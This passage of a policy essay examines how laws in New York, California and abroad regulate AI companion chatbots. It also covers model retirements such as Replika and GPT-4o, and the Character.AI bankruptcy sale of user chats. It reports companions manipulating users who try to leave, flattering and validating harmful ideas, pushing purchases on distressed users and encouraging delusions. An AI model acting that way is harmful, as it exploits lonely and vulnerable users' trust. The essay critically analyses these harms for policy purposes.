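Two examples illustrate that criticism. If a 16-year-old writes that her dog has died and the chatbot replies "I'm so sorry", it has arguably suggested that it feels human emotion. If she asks why Hamlet hesitates and it answers "I think he's afraid", it has arguably offered a personal opinion. A sensible attorney general wouldn't sue over either reply, but a company facing a penalty of $25,000 per violation may not want to rely on that.

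A worse problem is that the ban on using personal information from earlier sessions makes no exception for safety. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he has been thinking about killing himself, and on Tuesday asks how many of his mother's pills are dangerous. A careful system would connect the two conversations, but the ban would not allow it. The attorney general would do well to write an exception into the regulations. The ban on unprompted questions about emotions might also stop a chatbot from asking a child who seems withdrawn whether she is all right.

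Most of these rules, if applied to Ana, would take away what she pays for. Her companion couldn't tell her it would miss her, ask how she was sleeping, or mention something she had told it last week. She wouldn't lose anything she wants under some of the others, such as those against urging her to keep secrets from her doctor or putting engagement ahead of her safety. If legislators extend the list to adults, they should start with those.

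Other states have regulated parts of the relationship. Idaho, for example, has rules on chatbots' claims of sentience and users' emotional dependence. Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong.

### Three kinds of rule

Fraser and colleagues sort rules for companion chatbots into three kinds. "Locks and blocks", such as age checks and bans on sexual content, limit who can use a chatbot and what it can generate. Relational measures deal with unhealthy dynamics between the user and the chatbot, even if no single message is harmful. Accountability measures require companies to document, test or report what they do. They compare the two American laws of 2025, Australia's online safety code, and OpenAI's policies for its own products.

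The table also applies these categories to the 2026 laws. The last two rows follow Fraser and colleagues' judgments. Crisis referrals don't fit neatly into any category, but they are listed under relational measures because they respond to the user's condition.

| Rules | Limits on access and content | Relational measures | Accountability measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | None | Reminders that the companion isn't human, crisis referrals | None |
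| California, 2025 | Protocol against suicidal content, limits on sexual material for minors | Crisis referrals, break reminders for minors | Published protocol, yearly figures |
| California, 2026 (minors) | Age checks | Memory and notifications off by default, time limits | Risk assessments, audits, published policy |
| New York, 2026 (minors) | Age checks, bans on sexual content and promotion of self-harm | Bans on implied relationships, claimed emotions, flattery and long-term personal memory | None |
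| Australia's code | Strong | Could be stronger | Very strong |
| OpenAI's own policies | Age prediction | The strongest of those compared | Weak |

California requires companies to study their products and show the results to an auditor, but it has few rules on what a companion may say to a child. New York specifies the behavior in detail but doesn't require anyone to measure it. Fraser and colleagues argue that good regulation needs all three kinds of requirement. A state could get close by combining California's audits with a shorter, clearer version of New York's list.

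The strongest relational measures in the comparison were voluntary. OpenAI can withdraw its policies at any time, and outsiders have limited means of checking them.

### Australia, China and the European Union

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a national regulator, administers the country's code under the Online Safety Act of 2021. A standing regulator can question a company before anyone has been hurt, while an American state attorney general usually has to build a lawsuit before learning much about the company.

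China has addressed dependence most directly. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interaction. Under the draft, providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence and intervene when a user showed extreme emotion or signs of addiction. They would also have to show a pop-up reminder after two hours of continuous use and provide an easy way to leave, so the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' audit would be hard to defend. These protections cover adults. But to assess Ana's emotional state, a provider would have to analyze it continuously, and in China she would have more reason to worry about who else might see the result.

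The European Union relies mainly on disclosure. Fraser and colleagues describe companions as a low-risk application under its AI Act, subject only to basic transparency obligations. The act also bans AI systems that cause significant harm through manipulation or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A companion that exploited a lonely user's feelings might be banned on these grounds, but getting the user to make a $300 purchase would probably not count as significant harm. Data protection law has had more effect so far, including a €5 million Italian fine against Replika's maker.

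### Congress and the executive order

Congress hasn't settled on a rule. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. In June 2026, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the less restrictive SAFE KIDS Act. Curtis said parents should be confident that AI tools aren't "fostering unhealthy emotional dependence", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

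The House of Representatives passed a package of child safety measures on June 29, 2026, but the Senate had different versions of some of them, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators called the House package "toothless". None of these measures had created a federal duty by the end of November.

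Existing law gives federal regulators some power over companion chatbots. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test the chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. An inquiry like this doesn't give users any rights.

Federal law could still pre-empt, or override, state laws. The December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome ones. The law firm Nelson Mullins points out that the order doesn't have the pre-emptive force of an act of Congress. The task force would have to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution, for instance by restricting speech or burdening trade between states. Because the order exempts child safety, the laws most at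 risk may be those that protect people like Ana.

Gluck told Levy that California's and New York's approaches could become models for other states when legislatures reconvene in 2027.

### Proposals for a general duty of care

Some advocates want Congress to impose a broad duty instead of listing features. *It's Time for Accountability* (November 30, 2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes requiring chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors when designing, developing and operating their products. Companies would have to show reasonable care by testing their products for child safety and publishing the results.

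The group's policy analyst, Allie Maloney, gives several reasons not to rely on companies' promises. By one count, large AI companies kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Leaked documents showed that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, aiming to improve "re-engagement and user retention". And when careful companies add safeguards, teenagers can move to apps that have fewer, whereas a legal duty would apply to all companies.

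In October 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Maloney thinks that under a duty of care OpenAI would probably have caught the problem before release. That may be true, but mostly because of the required tests, and a legislature could require tests without a general duty, as California has.

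Maloney's proposal is for minors, while Fraser and colleagues make a broader case that would cover Ana. They think present laws, like most risk regulation, are weak because they start from a list of defined harms and prescribe how companies must manage each one. The risks of companions are hard to list in advance because they develop over billions of ordinary exchanges. Vulnerable groups are also hard to list, because everyone is dependent at some times and in some circumstances. A rule written for children won't cover a bereaved adult.

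Their deeper objection is that even a provider that manages every listed risk still has the power to decide how an intimate relationship will go for millions of people, and what it may be used to sell. They call this power "control through intimacy". A general duty would make the provider answer for how it uses that power, including in ways no legislator has anticipated.

The proposed duty would also require empathy and responsiveness from providers. Courts can do little to enforce empathy, since they can't order a company to feel anything. Responsiveness is more practical to enforce because a court can ask whether a provider gave users a way to report problems, whether anyone read the reports, and what the company did next.

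### Specific rules or a general duty

The advantage of specific rules is certainty. A New York provider knows how often it must remind users that the companion isn't human, and a regulator can quickly check whether it does. A provider with a duty to take "reasonable" care may not learn what that duty required until a jury decides, perhaps years after the provider designed the product.

But certainty also makes it easy to comply without protecting anyone. Ana's provider could follow both 2025 laws, remind her every day that her companion is software, and still have the companion sell her a lifetime plan when she is upset one evening. It could even keep the companion's manipulative goodbyes. Fraser and colleagues reasonably argue that narrow rules leave most of the provider's power intact.

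If the duty is vague, a small company that can't tell how much affection from a chatbot is reasonable may remove the affection altogether, or stop serving people who seem distressed. Large companies can afford lawyers to defend their choices. The duty would also be weak where nobody can prove harm, and the evidence on ordinary use is too mixed for a court to say that two hours a day is unreasonable.

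A duty of care would not necessarily cover the sale either. Maloney's version concerns foreseeable harm, and losing $300 may not count. To cover the sale, legislators would need a duty of loyalty like the one Frei and Sparzynski suggest, or a rule that a companion may not present a purchase as a way to keep the relationship. The narrow rule seems better here because sales messages are easy to identify in a chat log and an honest company loses almost nothing by obeying it.

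The general duty is most useful for cases that a list of specific rules leaves out. Road safety law is roughly similar, in that speed limits cover ordinary conditions but a driver who keeps to the limit in thick fog can still be careless. SB 243 already allows for this by leaving other duties in place, but it relies on judges to decide what they are. If a legislature stated the general duty, Ana's lawyers wouldn't have to prove that a companion provider belongs in the same category as innkeepers and bus companies.

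Timing is another reason to have both. People usually enforce a duty of care after someone has been hurt, and by then the company may be unable to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Tests and audits before release don't depend on whether the company can pay damages later.

### Free-speech challenges

American laws also have to survive the First Amendment, and some provisions are more vulnerable than others. In July 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Hochul to veto New York's second law in a letter that opened by affirming children's right to security and privacy online (CCIA, 2026). She signed the law almost four months later. Parsons expects groups to bring challenges if states pass more restrictive laws that come close to First Amendment rights.

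Disclosure rules are probably the safest from legal challenge. Courts often let states require businesses to give customers factual, uncontroversial information, and "you are talking to software" is plainly factual. A mandatory warning that companion chatbots cause dependence would be easier to challenge, because research doesn't clearly establish that they do so for most users.

New York's list is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A rule against opinions or flattery depends on what the chatbot's words mean, and courts are usually very suspicious of such rules. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, and held that a state can't create a new category of forbidden speech just because the audience is young. New York can answer that a game's author has something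 to express, while nobody at a chatbot company decided that the chatbot should tell a particular child it loved her. Conway's doubts about whether a language model's output is speech would help the state, but no appeals court has endorsed them.

The sexual-content rules are easier to defend under the First Amendment, since states have long had more freedom to keep sexual material from children than other speech. But it isn't clear that *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which upheld age checks for pornographic websites, also supports them for a chatbot that helps with homework and offers sympathy.

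Even California's procedural approach carries some legal risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a requirement in an earlier California law that companies report how their online services might expose children to harmful content, because it compelled them to express views on a contested subject. Companies could make the same objection to Adam's Law, which requires them to assess psychological harm and publish a safety policy. The state's best reply is that it is asking companies about the effects of their own products, as it might ask a toy manufacturer, not whether other people's writing is fit for children.

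A general duty of care is harder to strike down in advance because it doesn't prohibit specific words. The free-speech question would still arise in individual cases, when a jury had to decide whether something the chatbot said was careless. Rules about what the provider does around the conversation avoid more of that question. A legislature can regulate when a companion sends its first message, what data it keeps, whether it offers a purchase to someone in distress, and how easily a user can leave. In most of these cases, a judge wouldn't have to decide whether a chatbot's affection is speech.

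## What is owed when a companion is changed, sold or shut down

Neither of the 2025 laws stops Ana's provider from changing her companion's personality overnight. A duty of care is hard to apply to such a change because the provider may have made it to protect people. If the provider discovered that the companion gave bland replies to suicidal users, it would have to retrain the model, and the retraining might also remove the patience and humor that Ana relies on. The change would hurt some users, but leaving the companion alone would endanger others, and some people might be in both groups.

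### Replika, GPT-4o and teenagers on Character.AI

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children. Luka, Replika's maker, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide, although it had been selling the feature to subscribers. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". On February 12, the founder, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that the new filters were necessary for safety and "here to stay", according to the blog post *replika your money or your wife* (2023). Kuyda had said that most subscribers had a romantic relationship with their companion, so Luka could foresee how many people the change would hurt.

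In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues used the update as a natural experiment. They tested whether users felt that their companion had become someone else, which they call "identity discontinuity", and whether this explained their grief. Users who felt this way mourned more and valued the new version less than the original. The team also predicted that users would mourn a lost companion more than other things, such as an app, a car or a game character, and the results supported this.

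Subscribers had also lost something they paid for, so some of the distress may have been ordinary anger at a company. But people who miss a feature don't usually describe the rest of the product as a stranger. Lange cites a separate study of Reddit posts in which users treated the removed features as part of who their companions were and called their loss a betrayal. In March, Luka let existing users switch back, but accusations of censorship continued, according to the newsletter *Goodreads, bleak spam and bad dating apps*.

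OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then restored it for paying customers after the protests of August 2025. Early in 2026, the company announced that it would end access to the model through its programming interface that February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, found users who regarded the model as an irreplaceable individual. One, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another credited the model with saving them from anxiety and depression.

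Many of these users called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, which compares several generations of GPT models, concludes that something other than empathy had changed. That doesn't make the users' grief a mistake, because someone who loses a friend isn't consoled by meeting an equally kind stranger. However, a duty to keep GPT-4o running would have obliged OpenAI to go on offering a product that Zane Shamblin's parents blame for their son's death.

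In 2025, Character.AI ended a whole category of relationships by stopping users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a step it called "extraordinary" and more conservative than its peers' policies, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company announced the change in late October and gave teenagers about four weeks, limiting them to two hours a day at first and then lowering the limit. Replika's users had received less preparation. There is little public evidence on how the teenagers coped, so it is hard to say whether the gradual ending helped.

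*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analyzed discussions in online communities of companion users and offers some evidence on what makes an ending easier. Users who grieved intensely also tended to see the companion strongly as human. Users who thought a change was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix the companion, while those who had chosen to end the relationship themselves showed more closure. Those who chose to leave may already have been readier to do so, but the finding about reversible changes is a reason to doubt that restoring GPT-4o for an indefinite period was kind. The study found no platform with a deliberate process for ending these relationships.

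### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). Only one of 28 potential buyers had made an offer, which was unusable. The company's banker blamed the lawsuits and the threat of regulation (Rijo, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, 2026).

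The company asked the court to let it sell its assets, including its users' conversations, "free and clear" of other people's claims. The US Trustee, a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, told the court that the app had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, as Ana does with her companion. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a chatbot's assurance, included in the Trustee's filing, that it was "a safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without the user's permission. The Trustee called the company's actual privacy policy "ambiguous" and thought it suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories.

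Under American bankruptcy law, if selling personal information would break a company's own privacy policy, the judge must have an independent ombudsman appointed and weigh the privacy issues before approving the sale. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), a court ordered such an appointment at the urging of states, and the Trustee selected Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert.

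On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which its backers had incorporated the day before, to open the bidding at $10 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the bidder's contract called for a court order that would transfer the chats "without requiring any further consent" and clear the buyer of liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI made promises in the contract about users' consent and age checks, but these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer promised nothing about privacy or safety after that. An earlier draft had left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia requested, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

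Forty-two attorneys general objected on November 23 to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats included confessions to "therapist" characters, and the company had linked them to IP addresses and to risk scores for users it had flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could have refused deletion requests and resold the data. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale and to impose conditions that protect users.

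Judge Brendan Shannon accepted the opening bid on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the December 1 auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. It would receive the brand, the website and apps, the AI models, and adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories. It would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to Character.ai's post *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a separate, non-exclusive license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The license excludes the app and the chats.

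As of December 5, 2026, Judge Shannon had not approved either deal, so no conditions were final. The court will hear arguments on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete both deals around December 31. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) urges the court to wait until it knows how the company built its models, because the company may have had no legal right to some of the data it used.

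Leaving minors' accounts out of the transfer gives the attorneys general part of what they wanted. But the company can only exclude the minors it knows about, so a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult may still have her chats included.

The company says that transferring adults' chats isn't a sale to a data buyer, because the transfer lets people keep using their accounts. It has a point. If Ana's provider went bankrupt and deleted everything, it would protect her secrets but destroy her companion. A transfer would preserve the companion but give her secrets to a firm she has never heard of. Users could reasonably disagree about which is better, which is a strong argument for asking them.

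The buyer's cash bid equals about three months of Character.AI's recent losses, so the buyer can't run the app as before. It will have to cut costs or earn more from users, and either is likely to change the companions. Conditions that end when the sale closes would therefore end just as users began to need them.

### How professionals end a relationship of trust

Doctors and lawyers can stop working for someone, but they have to give notice and help with the handover. Under the American Medical Association's ethics code, doctors should give patients enough notice to find another doctor and help transfer their care. A doctor who drops a patient in the middle of necessary treatment without reasonable notice can be liable for abandonment. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who withdraws from a case must give reasonable notice, allow time to hire someone else, hand over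 the client's papers and refund unearned fees.

The model rules also cover the sale of a law practice. The seller must write to every client, and clients can take their files and go elsewhere. Clients who don't respond within 90 days are presumed to consent to the transfer. If the seller can't reach a client, a judge has to authorize the transfer. The buyer can't raise clients' fees to pay for the purchase. Character.AI's users told its characters things that many people would tell only a lawyer or a doctor, yet the November contract gave users none of these protections.

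The comparison with doctors and lawyers is imperfect because a new doctor can continue a treatment by reading the patient's records, but for some users a new model with the same records isn't the same companion. Rui's user presumably still had the old conversations. Companion users therefore benefit less than patients from transferred records and need more help with the ending itself.

Psychotherapy is a better guide because the relationship is a large part of what the therapist provides. The American Psychological Association's ethics code generally requires psychologists to prepare clients for the end of therapy and suggest alternatives where appropriate. It also requires them to end therapy that is clearly harming the client.

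### Lange's principles and corporate responsibility

Lange's argument about the power to rewrite a relationship leads to three design principles:

- *Commitment calibration:* a provider shouldn't design a companion to make commitments that the provider won't keep. If the companion says "I'll always be here for you", the provider should stand behind what this conveys or stop the companion from saying it.
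- *Separation of interests:* a provider should keep its commercial interests apart from its power to change companions. Lange suggests considering independent review of updates that affect established relationships, mandatory notice periods, and limits on making money from intimate disclosures.
- *Continuity assurance:* a provider that can't guarantee the continuity its product implies should stop implying it, or else offer advance notice of personality changes with a period for opting out, a way to export the conversation history, and help with the transition if the service closes.

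Commitment calibration is the easiest of these duties to meet, and it would prevent some of the grief because users would have less reason to expect permanence. But a disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the companion kept promising to stay forever.

According to Lange, the philosophers Nick Munn and Dan Weijers argued in 2022 that companies are responsible for protecting the friendships their products make possible, especially against one-sided termination, and proposed a model of corporate social responsibility. Lange later reached a similar conclusion but derives the provider's obligations from its control over the companion, so they don't depend on voluntary commitments.

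Munn and Weijers are right to treat the ending as a separate responsibility, because a company can behave well for years and still do great harm in its last week. But voluntary responsibility is least reliable when a company is closing, because it has no future customers to win and, in bankruptcy, its managers have to get as much as they can for its creditors. For the same reason, the duties Lange describes would need the force of law to survive a sale.

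Current law gives them little support. Negligence law rarely compensates people for grief alone, and Ana's terms of service probably let the provider change its software whenever it likes. California's Adam's Law comes closest because it requires child-safety assessments for substantially changed chatbots. A legislature could require these assessments to cover adults too, and to include harm that the change itself may cause.

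### What Ana's provider should have done

What the provider owed Ana depends partly on why it changed her companion. If it had found dangerous replies, it should have fixed them immediately, kept the rest of the personality as stable as it could, and told her the same day what had happened. A fixed notice period would be harmful in such cases. Lange describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate harmful ideas. OpenAI reversed it within days, and a mandatory month's notice would have delayed that reversal.

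If the provider only wanted a cheaper model or a livelier style, it had no reason to surprise her. Thirty days' notice would have been reasonable, by email and in the app, with a plain explanation of what would change. During that month she could have tried the new version while keeping the old one, which should have had a fixed end date. The provider shouldn't have used the companion's farewell to beg her to stay or to sell her anything.

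The provider also knew, or its software had detected, that she had recently said she wanted to die. The provider should not have made an optional change to her companion soon afterward, and should have offered her a conversation with a trained person.

Ana should also have been able to export her conversations, the companion's stored memories and its persona settings. At 40 words a minute, 850 hours of conversation is about 2 million words, or roughly 12 megabytes of plain text, and costs almost nothing to send. She could keep the export as a record of her first 14 months of talking about her grief, and another service might be able to use it, but it wouldn't recreate the companion.

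Keeping the old version running costs more. If this costs F dollars a month in servers and staff, whatever the number of users, and N people still use it, the extra cost per person is

F / N.

Suppose F is $100,000 and the provider has 50,000 users. One month of overlap then costs $2 per user. If 2 percent of users want half an hour with a support worker who costs $40 an hour, that adds $20,000, or 40 cents per user. The total is $2.40 per user, or 12 percent of one month's subscription. These figures are invented, but a large provider could still afford a decent transition if the true costs were several times higher. A provider with 500 users and the same fixed costs would have to spend $200 per user, so a reasonable standard would require less of it, perhaps only notice and an export.

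If Ana bought her lifetime plan to keep the old companion, the provider should also offer to refund the unused part, just as a lawyer returns unearned fees. The refund could cost far more than the transition, and it might discourage companies from selling lifetime access to a companion they may soon replace.

### Running a product forever

No company can promise to run a product forever, and it shouldn't have to, because the cost per user rises as people stop using it. If only 500 of those 50,000 people still used the old version after a year, the formula gives a cost of $200 a month for each of them, ten times what Ana pays. Old models may also have security flaws, and the staff who understand them leave.

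A duty to end a relationship carefully doesn't forbid ending it. Doctors can retire, for example, but rules on patient abandonment govern how they do it. Lange states that, under obligations based on reliance, a firm need not continue the relationship forever but must not cultivate reliance while withholding the protection that reliance requires.

Bankruptcy is a harder problem, because a company without money can't pay for a transition. *Goodreads, bleak spam and bad dating apps* mentions that the rival app Soulmate AI shut down unexpectedly in September 2023. A right to sue wouldn't have kept it open another month. A regulator could therefore require companion providers to set aside enough money in advance to cover a month of operation, exports and support. At Character.AI's rate of loss, the month of operation alone would have required about $8 million to $9 million. Small companies would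 find this difficult, so the requirement should probably apply only to providers with more than a certain number of users.

### Prolonging a harmful dependence

A continuity duty could also protect the relationships that most need to end. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to campaign against its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. If a provider had to satisfy its most devoted users before changing a model, the models that created the most dependence would be the hardest to retire.

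This is a good argument against giving users a veto, and it also counts against a generous version of Lange's opt-out period. If users get stuck when they think a change might be reversed, keeping the old version available "for now" may keep them stuck. A short overlap with a firm end date seems better. The provider would also be wise not to charge extra for the overlap, since it would then profit from a fear of loss that its own decision had caused.

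The objection doesn't justify abrupt endings, however. If Ana depends too much on her companion, taking it away overnight is an especially risky way to help her, because a sudden loss is likely to hurt dependent people most. The teenagers on Character.AI had a stronger claim to protection than Ana and less right to choose for themselves, yet the company still gave them about a month's notice. If a companion is actively endangering someone, for instance by encouraging a delusion or a suicide plan, the provider should stop it at once and use the money it would have spent on a transition to pay for human help.
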